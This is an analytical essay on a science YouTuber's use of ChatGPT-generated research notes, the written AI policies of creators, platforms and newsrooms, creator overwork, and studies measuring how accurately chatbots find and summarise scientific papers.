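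The communicator's wording is original and livelier than the chatbot's note. Rounding 72% to three quarters is harmless, and a human writer would have done the same. But the note presents a count of nearby stars as a claim about all stars, which may be true but is not what the authors measured. It also omits their warning that they may have missed some red dwarfs. Any they missed would raise the true share and strengthen the communicator's point.

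The end of the spoken sentence is the furthest from the paper, which counted stars and did not examine which of them people can see without a telescope. The note contrasted common stars with bright ones, and the communicator turned that contrast into "you have never seen one", a claim that needs its own source. The contrast is also the most interesting idea in the sentence and could easily become the thesis of the video. The chatbot would then have supplied the thesis, even though the communicator used it only for research and wrote every word.

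If the communicator had opened the paper, they could have seen the 30 light years figure and the warning. The same note would then have done little harm, because it would only have reminded them of something they had already read.

The line that started the controversy is an even harder case. Green's statement that a word is a human invention, made by bodies and brains together, is a way of putting things rather than a finding someone can look up in a paper. Outsiders can't tell whether his generated notes contained anything like it. If they did, he took mostly phrasing and framing from them, which would be hard to call research.

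People who accept AI as a research aid disagree about where to stop. Under the Canadian association's guidelines, as Lavender presents them, members may use AI for summarising but should avoid or limit it for "original research synthesis", which roughly means working out what a set of papers shows as a whole. By that standard, the note about red dwarfs would be acceptable if it came from a single paper, even though it was wrong. Future Tools' writer lets a chatbot rearrange a rambling voice memo into an outline as long as it doesn't change the words, while Green's new rules forbid outlining with an LLM altogether.

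The most defensible practice is to let the chatbot find the papers, then read them and take notes without it. But this gives up much of the productivity Zeitlin noticed. If finding the papers for a video takes two hours and reading them takes ten, a chatbot that only finds them can save at most two of those twelve hours. The communicator can save more only by letting it do the reading too.

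## Written rules, agreed with the audience

Joe Hanson told Scientific American that people who look for "a universal rule" will always be disappointed, since different audiences may be comfortable with different uses of AI. He advises science communicators to be honest with their own audience, listen to the reaction, and use it to decide whether to keep using AI. According to Plagiarism Today, some channels could have used AI without any trouble, and a few audiences would feel more betrayed by a creator who refused to.

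Green's own proposal is more formal. Future Tools reports that he wants every creator to write an AI policy and put it in their video descriptions, so that viewers know what they are getting. Marina Bolotnikova, a senior reporter at Vox, discussed his case on WNYC radio in *Your Personal AI Policy* and drew a similar lesson, that people need a personal AI policy.

The best argument for written rules is Green's admission that his own process was no longer clear to him. He probably asked a chatbot for papers, found its summaries useful, and under deadline started using them as his notes without ever deciding to. Someone with a written rule has at least a chance of noticing when they break it. The public seems to like the idea too. *Creator’s AI controversy is a reminder to talk openly*, from Trusting News, an American project that helps journalists earn trust, cites a survey in which 72% said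 journalists should use AI only with guardrails in place.

Future Tools' writer decides what to put in such a policy by asking what one would lose by automating each task. Software could run the whole Future Tools site, finding and posting AI news every day, but the writer would then stop reading the news and have less to say about it on camera.

### Green's five rules

Chris Hall, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, printed the policy that Green presented on 7 August in the UTS commentary. Lightly reworded, the rules are:

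1. No LLM will write, edit or outline any part of a script.
2. The thesis of a video will always come from a human.
3. No image or music in a video will be AI-generated. If some gets in by accident, Green will make his best efforts to remove it.
4. Green will never trust an LLM's output as a source.
5. Informational and educational videos will link to primary sources in their descriptions.

There is a good reason for the ban on outlines. A contributor to The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, wrote later that month that people form and come to understand an argument by writing it, so "outsourcing writing means outsourcing thinking". Ordering the points is a large part of that work, and arguably matters more than choosing the words.

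The ban on editing is harder to apply. Plagiarism Today's *Why I’m Adding an AI Disclosure to My Site* notes that grammar checkers were uncontroversial five years ago, but that many of the companies behind them now advertise themselves as "AI-first". If Green accepts a comma from one of these checkers, an LLM may have edited his script. Nobody is likely to mind, but he will have to decide for himself what counts as editing.

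### The rules applied to July's videos

Rule 3 covers the graphic of the spheres if AI made it. Green had already cut that part of the video in July, as the rule would now require. But the problem with the graphic was its mathematics. If a human illustrator had squared the radius instead of cubing it, the picture would be badly wrong and still comply with all five rules. Rule 4 concerns only LLMs, and hardly anyone would link to a paper for the volume of a sphere. None of the rules requires anyone to check the figures before a video goes out.

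"I appreciate the pushback" would break rule 1 if an LLM had written it into a script. Green says he ad-libbed it, which would not break any rule.

If Green speaks from notes and never writes a script, a chatbot's sentence could pass from the notes into the video without an LLM having written any part of "a script". He surely doesn't mean to allow that, but a rule covering every word he speaks would have been safer. The web developer Josh Comeau promises something similar in *My Personal AI Policy*, telling readers that he wrote every word on his blog.

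The rules are least clear about generated notes, which are what Green actually admitted to using. Rule 4 forbids him to trust such notes but lets ChatGPT write them if he checks each fact against the paper. If he then keeps the notes' order, a chatbot has in effect outlined his script, which rule 1 forbids. If he takes his main idea from them, as could easily have happened in the red dwarf example, he breaks rule 2.

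Green might not notice if he broke rule 2, either, because keeping it depends on remembering where his ideas came from. Future Tools' writer describes how someone can read a thought in a ChatGPT answer, forget its source, and repeat it to the camera a week later as their own. A sixth rule, against AI-generated notes, would have been much easier to follow.

### Finding papers with ChatGPT

Green may still ask ChatGPT for papers, which is the use he described on Reddit. He may also have it summarise them, explain a term or help him build an app. None of the rules requires him to tell viewers when he does. He has to link to his primary sources, but the links don't show whether he found them through a chatbot, a librarian or a database search.

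Even if Green pastes the policy under every video, viewers will learn only what he never does with AI, and not how he used it for that video. Newsrooms that adopt the *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) from Poynter, an American journalism institute, promise to tell readers how and why they used AI if it played "a major role" in a story. Under that rule, Green wouldn't have to disclose that AI found one of the 50 papers for a video, but he probably would if it found 40.

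Hanson's approach requires such notices, whether they gain or lose trust, because viewers can't react to a use of AI they don't know about. Green's fans could react to his research habits only after they were already angry about something else. His new policy partly fixes this, since a close reader can infer that research with a chatbot is still allowed, but it would have been better to say so directly.

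Rule 5 is the most useful for accuracy. With a link to the star count in the earlier example, a viewer could find out in a few minutes that the astronomers had looked only within 30 light years. The link would not show that the communicator had read the paper, but it would let others read it.

### Complexly, YouTube and the newsrooms

Trusting News dates the AI policy at Green's company, Complexly, to 2023. Digiday's undated article *Why YouTube and TikTok creators aren’t going all-in on AI-generated videos* includes his remark that ChatGPT's words in a script would be a failure of that policy. He must have made the remark between 2023 and the end of 2025, well before anyone questioned his own notes.

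The remark was only about words, so by that standard someone could speak from ChatGPT's notes without breaching the policy if they rephrased everything. Green's personal rules are stricter because they also cover outlines, theses and sources.

Green linked to the company's policy only afterwards, when explaining himself, so it did little to prepare viewers. Trusting News concludes that having a policy is not enough. It advises people who use AI to say so in their everyday work, where the audience will see it, and to explain which tool they used, what it did and how they checked the result.

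YouTube requires much less disclosure. In March 2024, it began requiring creators to disclose AI-made or altered material that a viewer could mistake for a real person, place, scene or event (*How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*). This includes a cloned voice or a fake tornado moving towards a real town. But creators don't have to disclose using AI for "productivity", which includes generating scripts, ideas and captions. Google, YouTube's owner, also exempted outlines, thumbnails, titles and infographics in a list of examples it published for creators. So Green could have had ChatGPT write the whole episode, and used AI to generate the graphic of the spheres himself, without having to tell viewers.

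YouTube tightened its labelling in May 2026 but announced no change for scripts. According to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, the label for photorealistic AI content now appears directly below the player on long videos, and YouTube adds the label itself if its systems detect a significant amount of undeclared content of this kind. Creators who think the system is wrong can usually change the label, but not if they used YouTube's own AI tools or if the file's metadata marks it as fully AI-generated.

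Even a better-placed label may not tell viewers much. Plagiarism Today's writer, who listens to long astronomy videos while falling asleep, realised from odd pronunciations and tortured phrasing that one channel was using AI. The channel had disclosed this in a notice that "sound or visuals were significantly edited or digitally generated", but the writer had not seen it. Moving the notice up the screen would not help someone who is only listening. After reading the notice, the writer still couldn't tell whether AI had made the pictures, the narration, the script or all of it.

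Newsroom policies are closer to Green's. Wired's official AI policy was the first that the journalism site Nieman Lab had come across from a news outlet (*Wired tells readers what it will use generative AI for*, 2023). In December 2023, MIT News adopted guidelines under which humans continue to write the university's articles, newsletters and video scripts. Ars Technica, a technology and science news site, published a policy in 2026 that keeps AI from becoming "the author, the illustrator, or the videographer". Its staff may use AI tools elsewhere in their work, under oversight, and humans make every editorial decision.

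As written, Green's rules are as strict as these. The larger difference is that a newsroom has editors who can ask a reporter where a claim came from before publication. A creator rushing to finish a video for a personal channel may have nobody checking their claims.

Some individuals follow stricter rules than Green does. Comeau does not use AI for outlines, drafts, ideas or feedback on his blog, though he does use it to write code. He lists his one exception, a preview image for a post about AI. Veronica Explains rules out chatting with chatbots to cut corners in her education or her work. She also tells readers to assume that she does anything not on her list much as she did in the 2010s. Green's policy has no such default, so readers have to guess whether he allows a use he doesn't mention.

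The policies give quite different answers about three ways of using a chatbot:

| Policy | Asking it for papers | Speaking from its notes | Having it write the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Allowed | Allowed if he checks the facts and takes neither the outline nor the thesis from them | Forbidden |
| YouTube | Allowed, no disclosure | Allowed, no disclosure | Allowed, no disclosure |
| Poynter | Depends on which uses the newsroom approves | Summaries allowed, with disclosure if AI played a major role | Depends on which uses the newsroom approves |
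| Veronica Explains | Forbidden as a way of cutting corners | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Comeau | Forbidden for the blog | Forbidden for the blog | Forbidden for the blog |

A viewer who hears only that a creator "has an AI policy" therefore knows very little.

### What other creators and sponsors did

Five days after Green released his rules, Tubefilter's *Are creator AI disclosures going to be a thing?* (2026) discussed whether other creators would follow. In *AI IS A HARSH MISTRESS*, an issue of his newsletter about the creator business, Jim Louderback congratulated Green on apologising and being so transparent.

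The rethinking that Cobb reported in late August did not necessarily mean cutting back on AI. By 1 October, Mercante (2026) was reporting in *The creator economy's stance on AI is shifting* that creators were building AI tools into their work. Mercante also asked at what point this would make everything look the same.

There are few named examples of people who changed their practice because of Green, and it is hard to credit him with either of the two below. Future Tools' writer published a list of acceptable uses in response to the affair, but had already been giving AI less work for some time, after learning more about how it works. Comeau last updated his policy on 20 November and says he wrote it because a few people had asked how he used LLMs.

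Sponsors had begun asking about AI before the controversy. EMARKETER, a market research company, reported that compatible stances on AI had become "another box to check" when brands and creators decide whether they suit each other. One artist it interviewed, Coates, was happy to use AI to speed up work or help with decisions but not to depict characters. He explained that a Black artist making Black art knows how to draw an afro and braids. Asking only whether he uses AI would miss that distinction, so sponsors have their own reasons to want a creator's rules in writing. This does not show that sponsors changed their terms after August.

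### Promises that outsiders cannot check

Adam Ragusea, a YouTuber with more than 2.5 million subscribers, saw the affair as a chance to examine how fact-based media businesses online are "setting and enforcing editorial standards". Green set his standards in about a week, but enforcing them will be harder because viewers have only his word that no LLM outlined a script. They can open the links he gives and can sometimes tell that an image came from AI, but they can't check where a thesis originated.

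Hall is fairly optimistic about enforcement. Hall interviewed fact-based YouTubers for a PhD and found that they shared norms that would fit in a journalists' code, although few had written them down. They try to get facts right and correct their errors, are open about their sources, and disclose sponsorships. Neither YouTube nor any regulator forces them to. Hall argues that they do it anyway, at some cost in revenue, because they answer to themselves, to each other and above all to their audiences.

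Hall also gives a case that doesn't depend on interviews, where people tend to describe their own ethics generously. After Johnny Harris left Vox to become a full-time YouTuber, at least four other channels published videos checking his facts. They criticised his accuracy, his openness about sources and his disclosure of commercial deals. Harris engaged with them and changed his practices, and he now links to his sources in his video descriptions, as Green's fifth rule requires.

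This is good evidence that YouTubers can police accuracy and sourcing, but weaker evidence that they can police the use of AI. Harris's critics could compare his finished videos with published facts, but a critic would need Green's drafts or chat history to show that ChatGPT had outlined one of his scripts.

Green could make some of this checkable by keeping his notes and drafts for each video and letting a colleague at Complexly look through a few of them every month. Naming the people who work on a video also helps, because an outsider can at least look them up and ask them. Plagiarism Today describes how the YouTube channel History of the Universe, which viewers have accused of using AI, credits its narrator, artists and editors in its descriptions.

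A written policy can be useful even if nobody ever checks it. Plagiarism Today's writer drew up a disclosure partly to set "rules and boundaries for myself". Green says his trouble was losing track of what he was doing, and clear rules help with that, though a liar could publish the same five rules as Green and ignore them all.

Written rules help only if they can be broken. Trusting News suggests that people nervous about a rigid policy write "we typically" or "we won't usually" instead of "we always" or "we never". That wording protects the author, since almost any lapse is compatible with "typically", but it gives viewers little to rely on. Green mostly chose "no", "never" and "always". One slip will now count as a broken promise, but that risk is worth taking to make a meaningful promise.

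### When the audience is comfortable with a mistake

Hanson's advice to follow the audience's reaction has a different weakness. Communicators can learn from the reaction which uses of AI will lose them trust, but not whether their videos are accurate. Knitters spotted the errors in SciShow's video on knitting, but most viewers could not have. An audience that was comfortable with AI might stay comfortable with it even after a year of bad summaries.

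Many of Green's fans would be happiest if he never used a chatbot again, yet almost any current chatbot could have told him that the volumes in his graphic were wrong. His rules allow him to ask one about a graphic, but it's unclear whether he may ask one to look for mistakes in a finished script, because that is close to having it edited. If he decides that he may not, he will please those fans but lose an easy way to catch mistakes, though a human fact-checker could do the same job.

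It is also unclear whose reaction should count. The nerdfighters on Reddit were the easiest to hear, but a student who watches Crash Course the night before an exam probably cares more about whether the answer is correct than about how Green finds his ideas. Trusting News recommends that anyone planning to use AI start by asking their audience, and offers a survey they can copy. A survey is better than counting angry replies, although devoted fans are still the most likely to fill it in.

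Hanson distinguishes comfort from accuracy. He told Scientific American that people come to a science communicator for "a trusted interpreter of complex, hard-to-understand things", which they need because they can't easily check the science themselves. Viewers can say whether they want to hear a chatbot's ideas or object to how companies trained it, but they are much less able to judge how carefully someone has to read a paper on red dwarfs before explaining it.

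## The view that the fault lay in the workload

Kate Lindsay, who writes the internet culture newsletter Embedded, read Green's two statements and concluded that he "does not have a problem with AI" but with burnout, which she expects all creators to face soon. If she is right, giving up chatbots would not have helped him much, because he would still have had too many videos to make and would probably have found another shortcut.

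### What Green meant by "not healthy"

Lindsay was replying to coverage that treated Green almost as a patient. In *YouTuber Hank Green Apologises*, Kanchwala (2026) reported that Green had admitted his ChatGPT use had become compulsive. Pearl called Green "a living testament" to the theory that too much AI "melts content creators' brains", though he acknowledged that Green might put it differently. Donaldson wrote that Green's wife and brother thought he had "gone too deep into addiction".

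The dispute is mostly about the sentence on dopamine in the Reddit statement. In that sentence, Green mentioned "interacting with LLMs" and then "doing more and more and more and more". Dopamine is a brain chemical involved in motivation and reward, but people use the word loosely for any small thrill, and Green was not reporting a diagnosis.

Lindsay's reading relies on the words about doing more. They may explain the words about LLMs, in which case the thrill came from getting so much done, or they may name a separate thrill. The grammar allows both. Some of his other remarks are clearer:

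| Green's words | What they support |
|---|---|
| "a bad habit at a time when I've overcommitted myself" | Both: the habit was using generated notes, and the overcommitment helps explain it |
| "I need to get it out real fast" | Workload: he was describing how he felt about small video ideas when more important work was waiting |
| "disconnected me from where people are on this" | A problem with AI, since "this" most naturally means AI |
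| "I have not been managing my impulses well" | Either, because he did not say which impulses |
| "Neither of them think I've been being healthy" | Either, though it directly follows the passage about dopamine |

The last remark shows how the addiction story grew. The line under Pearl's headline describes Green's loved ones as worried about his "LLM use". That is a reasonable guess from the context, but Green's sentence about his wife and brother doesn't mention LLMs.

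Green's next actions are better evidence than his grammar, and they support Lindsay's view. He cut back on projects, but his new rules still let him ask ChatGPT for papers. If he had thought he was addicted to a chatbot, he would probably have given it up altogether, although people with bad habits often make exceptions for themselves.

### How saving time can fill the week

Lindsay treats AI and overwork as alternatives, but one can lead to the other. Suppose a creator makes four videos in a 40-hour week and spends five of the ten hours per video on research. If a chatbot cuts the research to two hours, each video takes seven hours, and the creator has 12 hours free each week.

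The creator could rest or read the papers more carefully, but has two more ideas waiting and decides to make those videos too. Six videos at seven hours each take 42 hours, two more than the creator has that week. The creator has to cut 20 minutes of work from each video, and the easiest thing to cut is the time spent opening the papers to check what the chatbot said about them.

By then the creator can't easily stop using the chatbot. Making six videos without it would take 60 hours, so the creator would have to drop videos that viewers or sponsors may have come to expect. If anything else goes wrong that week, the quickest fix is to give the chatbot more of the work, for instance by speaking from its notes.

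The shortage of time for checking comes from the decision to make two extra videos. With only one extra, the week would come to 35 hours and leave time for checking. Although no one has to fill the time the chatbot saves, using it makes an extra video seem like little work.

Green's account fits this view fairly well. According to APH Networks' *Popular YouTuber Steps Back From Video Creation Over AI Use*, he said he had felt pressure to release more videos and AI had helped him get more ideas out. He didn't say whether he took on too much and then turned to ChatGPT to cope, or whether using ChatGPT led him to take on too much. After a few months, it would be hard even for him to tell.

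### Eight months in a technology company

The best evidence that AI leads people to take on more work comes from Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and Aruna Ranganathan, an associate professor there. They published their early findings in Harvard Business Review in 2026. Ye described the research in an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school. For eight months Ye regularly visited an American technology company with 200 employees, watched people work, sat in on meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. The company offered everyone AI subscriptions but, according to ITPro, did not require anyone to use them.

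Employees worked faster and for more hours of the day, often without anyone asking them to. Ye found that they took on tasks that someone else would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so the day lost its natural breaks. They also worked on several tasks at once while AI ran in the background.

Green's Artemis app, which he built with Claude, looks like an example of the wider range of tasks. Without a chatbot, a science communicator might have hired a programmer to build it or, more likely, not made it at all.

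Ye was most surprised by a contrast in how people described their work. They felt momentum and a sense that they could do more while prompting and experimenting, but when they looked back over a longer period, some said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. This closely matches what Green wrote about dopamine. It also offers an explanation that doesn't involve addiction, since people can enjoy each hour of work even when the overall schedule is bad for them.

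Ye thinks the pattern can become a "vicious cycle", in which people who can do more produce more, others come to expect it, and the expectation leads them to take on still more. Constant switching and too little rest can then impair judgement and increase errors. The example of the six videos is slightly different, because there the shortage of time makes the creator rely more on the chatbot. Ye described rising expectations, not employees who stopped reading their sources, so the evidence for that step is mainly Green's own story.

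The study covers a single company and has no comparison group, so it can show how people with AI came to work more, but not how many of the extra hours they would have worked without it. Still, it counts against Lindsay's claim that Green's problem was burnout and not AI. If chatbots encouraged him as they seem to have encouraged these employees, AI was one cause of his workload.

### "AI brain fry"

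Rogelberg connected Green's case to "AI brain fry", another idea from 2026. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) used the phrase in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. In January 2026, they surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers, all at large companies according to Search Engine Journal. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced such fatigue. ITPro reports that the share was highest in marketing, at 26%, and about 9% among managers and leaders.

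Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that participants described a "buzzing" feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions. Those most at risk used several tools or oversaw several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. A finance director who had been going back and forth with AI could no longer tell whether the result "even made sense", which sounds a little like Green's remark that his own process wasn't clear to him.

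The resemblance doesn't go much further. The director was too tired to continue and had to return to the work the next day, while Green said he had been moving too fast. Rogelberg associates brain fry with using four or more tools at once, but Green named only ChatGPT in his apology.

The survey is also weaker evidence than its catchy name suggests. It asked people about fatigue that AI had caused, so tired workers had to decide whether to blame AI or the job. Most AI users did not report brain fry, and handing repetitive tasks to AI can reduce the strain.

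Bedard and her co-author Gabriella Kellerman told Axios that brain fry is different from burnout, which they described as chronic workplace stress that leads to exhaustion, negative feelings about work and reduced effectiveness. By that definition, "burnout" does not quite fit Green either. He thought his work had become worse, but he did not say that he was exhausted or had come to dislike it. If anything, he was enjoying it too much. Before the controversy, he told the host of the podcast Signed, "Sometimes I can't stop doing stuff." Lindsay's argument is stronger if "burnout" is replaced with "overcommitment".

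### Burnout among creators

Burnout seems to be common in Green's line of work. In the Creator Mental Health Study, which surveyed 542 full-time and part-time creators in North America, 62% reported burnout (Tubefilter, 2025). *Creator Mental Health Study Shows Rising Burnout & Financial Strain* specifies that they felt burnt out "sometimes or often". In a July 2025 survey for the marketing agency Billion Dollar Boy, 52% of creators said they had experienced burnout, and 37% had considered leaving the industry because of it (CosmeticsDesign-Europe, *52% of content creators say they've experienced "burnout"*, 2025).

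Both figures may be too high, since a survey about mental health is likely to attract people who have struggled with theirs. Even if accurate, they don't support Lindsay's prediction that all creators will soon face burnout. They also mostly reflect pressures other than AI. The main causes in the Billion Dollar Boy survey were creative fatigue, money, workload and constant screen time.

According to Fast Company Middle East, 69% of the North American creators had unpredictable or inconsistent incomes, and 65% said they obsessed over how their content performed. (Tubefilter gives the second figure as 69%, probably by mixing up the two.) Creators with five or more years in the job reported the most burnout, even though many of those who burned out early have presumably quit and wouldn't be in the sample.

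Green has been making videos for almost twenty years, but he is unusually secure. He told YouTube's blog that if Vlogbrothers suddenly got 30% fewer views, "it affects nothing", because no large staff depends on the channel. Money therefore can't explain much of the pressure he felt on Vlogbrothers, although it might explain more on channels that pay salaries.

### How far Green resembles an office worker

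Neither workplace study was about people like Green. The brain fry survey covered only full-time staff at large companies, and the Berkeley researchers studied a single firm. The survey's marketing staff are probably the closest to creators, since many of them also write and make videos for the public, but they usually have a fixed salary and a manager.

Creators get much of their pressure from audiences instead. Pillemer (2026), in *The creator economy is headed for $500 billion*, describes interviews with artists who had gained large followings online, many of whom came to question whether it was worth it. An illustrator with millions of followers described a deep sense of dread. Unlike office workers, creators can also lose income by taking a weekend off. Tubefilter (2018) reported that the video game streamer Ninja took a break of less than 48 hours and said it had lost him 40,000 subscribers.

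The same article contrasted creators who had to upload every day with the Green brothers, who were posting once a week on Vlogbrothers. By 2026 Hank Green also had a personal channel, two daily word puzzles and appearances in Complexly's shows. He seems to have started the puzzles by choice, like the Berkeley employees, who took on extra work that nobody had asked for.

Green differed from them more in who could stop him. Ye advises companies to protect time for concentration, let non-urgent AI output wait, and pause before major decisions so that someone can raise a counterargument. An employer can impose all of this, but Green had no boss on his personal channel. His wife and brother eventually told him he was overdoing it.

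"Ask Hank Anything" is different because it is a Complexly show. Green said he was "under a ton of pressure" to produce the episode with SoupyTime but didn't say where the pressure came from. If it came from a company schedule, he was closer to an ordinary overworked employee than his critics or Lindsay assumed, and a colleague could have moved the deadline.

### Plagiarists say the same

Jonathan Bailey, who writes Plagiarism Today and has studied plagiarism for decades, accepts most of the workload explanation. He thinks Green "has almost certainly taken on more than he can handle" and that the temptation to rely on AI is obvious. But he hears the same excuse from "out-and-out plagiarists". Although he doesn't put Green's conduct on the same scale as theirs, it scares him to hear the excuse from someone so prominent.

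Bailey's comparison shows that the workload explanation doesn't settle whether Green was wrong to speak from a chatbot's notes. A kind teacher may take into account that a student who copied an essay at three in the morning was exhausted, but the student still copied it. Likewise, if using the notes was wrong, Green's schedule only makes it more forgivable, and if it was acceptable, he didn't need an excuse. Someone who objects to how AI companies trained their models would object just as much if Green had been well rested when he used ChatGPT.

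Workload matters more to complaints about quality than to complaints about plagiarism. Another ten minutes might have been enough for Green to catch the mistake in the graphic of the spheres, and more time would have let him read the papers behind his generated notes. But checking a copied essay carefully doesn't make it a student's own work.

Overwork excuses Green less than it would excuse most people, such as a junior writer whose boss demands five scripts a day. Green started many of his projects himself and could drop some of them within days of the backlash, so he could presumably have dropped them earlier. However, he may not have noticed how overcommitted he was while ChatGPT was helping him keep up.

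Green's new rules restrict what an LLM may do for a video but not how many videos he makes. If Lindsay is even partly right, that is a gap, because Green would be most tempted to break the rules in another week when he had promised too much.

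## What chatbot research does to the work

A rushed week does more damage to a video if the chatbot is bad at research. Someone researching with ChatGPT can use it to find papers, summarise them, and frame the subject, which means deciding what is interesting about it and where to start. Chatbots now rarely name a paper that doesn't exist, at least when they can search the web, but they still make findings sound broader than they are. There is less evidence on framing, the task closest to what Green complained about, and most of it comes from older models.

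People still quote error rates from 2023, which are a poor guide to the version of ChatGPT Green was using in July 2026.

### Finding papers

An LLM working from memory produces a reference the same way it produces any other text, one likely fragment after another. A real astronomer's name, a sensible title and a well-known journal are all likely, so the reference can look ordinary even if the paper doesn't exist. In a 2023 study, Walters and Wilder had two models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and looked up all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) treats this study as the beginning of research on the problem.

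That paper also covers a later test of GPT-4o on mental health, in which the model invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. This is a problem for generalists, who are most likely to want help with less familiar subjects.

Newer models invent far fewer references. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, asked GPT-5.5 for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers, without letting it search. At low reasoning effort, 78.3% of the references matched a real publication. At high effort, 84.8% did, and 6.8% had no close match in any of four databases. Some of that 6.8% may also exist, since databases have gaps.

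GPT-5.1, an older model, did worse in *Citing Less Critically* (2026), which tested six models on supplying citations for passages of scientific text. About 30% of GPT-5.1's references matched no record. In a sample of 100 of these, 79 were made up or were real works with the wrong title, which implies that roughly 23% of all its references were faulty. The task was probably harder, because each reference had to suit a particular passage.

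The best result for the newest models comes from law. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested models on Thai statutes and checked whether each section they cited existed. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Scientific papers are harder to remember than numbered statutes, so the rates for papers won't be exactly the same. But outright invention seems to be disappearing from the strongest models.

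Current chatbots can search, so a communicator has little reason to rely on a model's memory. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful test of chatbot search for someone who makes videos about stars. Eight experts, all graduate students or postdocs, each chose a research project and searched for the most important papers. Students who didn't know the projects gave the same task to three chatbots from mid-2025. Of the 641 chatbot references that the team checked, 3% were to papers that did not exist, and 64% were to real papers but had at least one wrong detail, most often the first author.

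Naming the wrong first author is embarrassing in a journal article but fairly harmless in research for a video, as long as the communicator finds the right paper. ChatGPT Deep Research, a mode that searches at length before answering, made up no references and got every detail right in 78% of them. In July 2026 the team repeated one project with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, and all 40 references they checked had no errors. The test covered only one project, but it took place in the same month as Green's two videos.

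Links have been less reliable than titles. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) collected links cited by ten models with web search, mostly from 2024 and 2025. They counted a link as invented if it led nowhere and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. By that test, the models had invented 3 to 13% of their links. When they gave three models a small program for checking links, dead links fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1, they fell from 16.0% to 0.6%.

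A paper missing from the list is much harder to notice than a dead link. Hell and colleagues report that the experts' choices and the chatbots' overlapped by less than 6%, but the figure is low partly because of how they counted. It is a share of both lists combined. Measured against the experts' 194 papers alone, each chatbot found between 6% and 9%. The team also counted a match only if the expert and the chatbot had put the paper in the same category, so a paper that the expert called "recent" and the chatbot called "highly cited" counted as a miss. Each project had only one expert, so nobody knows how far two humans would have agreed.

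Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, got a similar result for CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025). Her team gave five AI research tools four award-winning papers and asked for related work. Most tools found under 6% of the papers the human authors had cited, and often none, though Semantic Scholar once found about half. When the team repeated the searches a few days later, many tools added dozens of new papers.

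A low overlap can also mean that the chatbot found good papers the expert had overlooked. In the physics study, ChatGPT-4o produced 118 references that the experts judged relevant but had not found themselves, along with 84 that they judged irrelevant. Given the relevant finds, it is easy to believe Green when he acknowledges that ChatGPT turned up papers he didn't know.

The chatbots tended to keep close to the keywords in the project description and miss the foundational work and neighbouring fields that the experts also covered. One project asked whether a certain kind of field could have driven the rapid expansion of the early universe. The expert chose 14 papers, many of them on the underlying theory of such fields, while both versions of ChatGPT stayed with cosmology. ChatGPT-4o found four of the 14. A year later, ChatGPT Pro 5.5 also found four, although its references contained no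 errors.

### Summarising them

A summary has to omit some details, and the easiest to drop are those that limit a finding, such as the dose, the length of the trial or the kind of patient. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for three ways a summary can broaden a finding. It may omit how many patients improved, so that "most patients in the trial improved" becomes "patients improve". It may put a past-tense result about the people studied into the present tense, as if it held for everyone. Or it may turn a description into advice.

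The study covered 4,900 summaries from ten models, mostly of abstracts from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a conclusion broadened in one of these ways. When ChatGPT-4o summarised the same abstracts, 65 of its summaries contained one. Adding an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies raised the figure to 80. Without that instruction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 such summaries, and the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 31.

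In a set of 100 full medical articles, the conclusions in summaries that experts had written for doctors were about as broad as those in the articles. The odds of a broadened conclusion were nearly five times as high in the chatbots' summaries. But those experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might not have done as well.

The counts overstate the harm somewhat. Peters and Chin-Yee include cases like a summary in which bariatric surgery "is associated" with less cancer where the abstract had "was associated", and the change of tense would mislead few viewers. The models also date from March 2025 or earlier, but that isn't reason enough to dismiss the result, because most of the newer models in the study broadened findings more than the older ones did.

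A drug trial from their data shows what a harmful case looks like and how to catch it. Dulaglutide is a diabetes drug that patients inject once a week. LLaMA 3.3, a model from Meta, summarised a trial by calling it "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes. Nothing in that sentence looks suspicious. The problems appear only beside the conclusion that the trial's authors wrote:

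| What to look up | LLaMA's summary | The authors' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Who took the drug? | Youths with type 2 diabetes | The same, with or without metformin or basal insulin |
| At what dose? | Not given | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week |
| Compared with what? | Not given | A placebo |
| For how long? | Not given | 26 weeks |
| What changed? | Blood sugar control | Blood sugar control, but not body mass index |
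| Was it safe? | Yes | Not mentioned |

Calling the drug "effective" is defensible, as long as the audience understands that it means better than a placebo over half a year. The trial can't show that the drug beats other treatments or that the benefit lasts. The conclusion doesn't give enough information to support "safe", so a communicator would have to check the side effects in the results before repeating it. The missing line about body mass index also matters, because many viewers will have heard of related drugs as weight-loss treatments.

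After the check, the communicator could say, "In a six-month trial, young people with type 2 diabetes controlled their blood sugar better on a weekly dose of this drug than on a placebo, but it made no difference to their BMI." This is longer than "there's now a safe drug for kids with diabetes" but still easy to follow. Checking one claim takes a few minutes, though a video may contain thirty claims.

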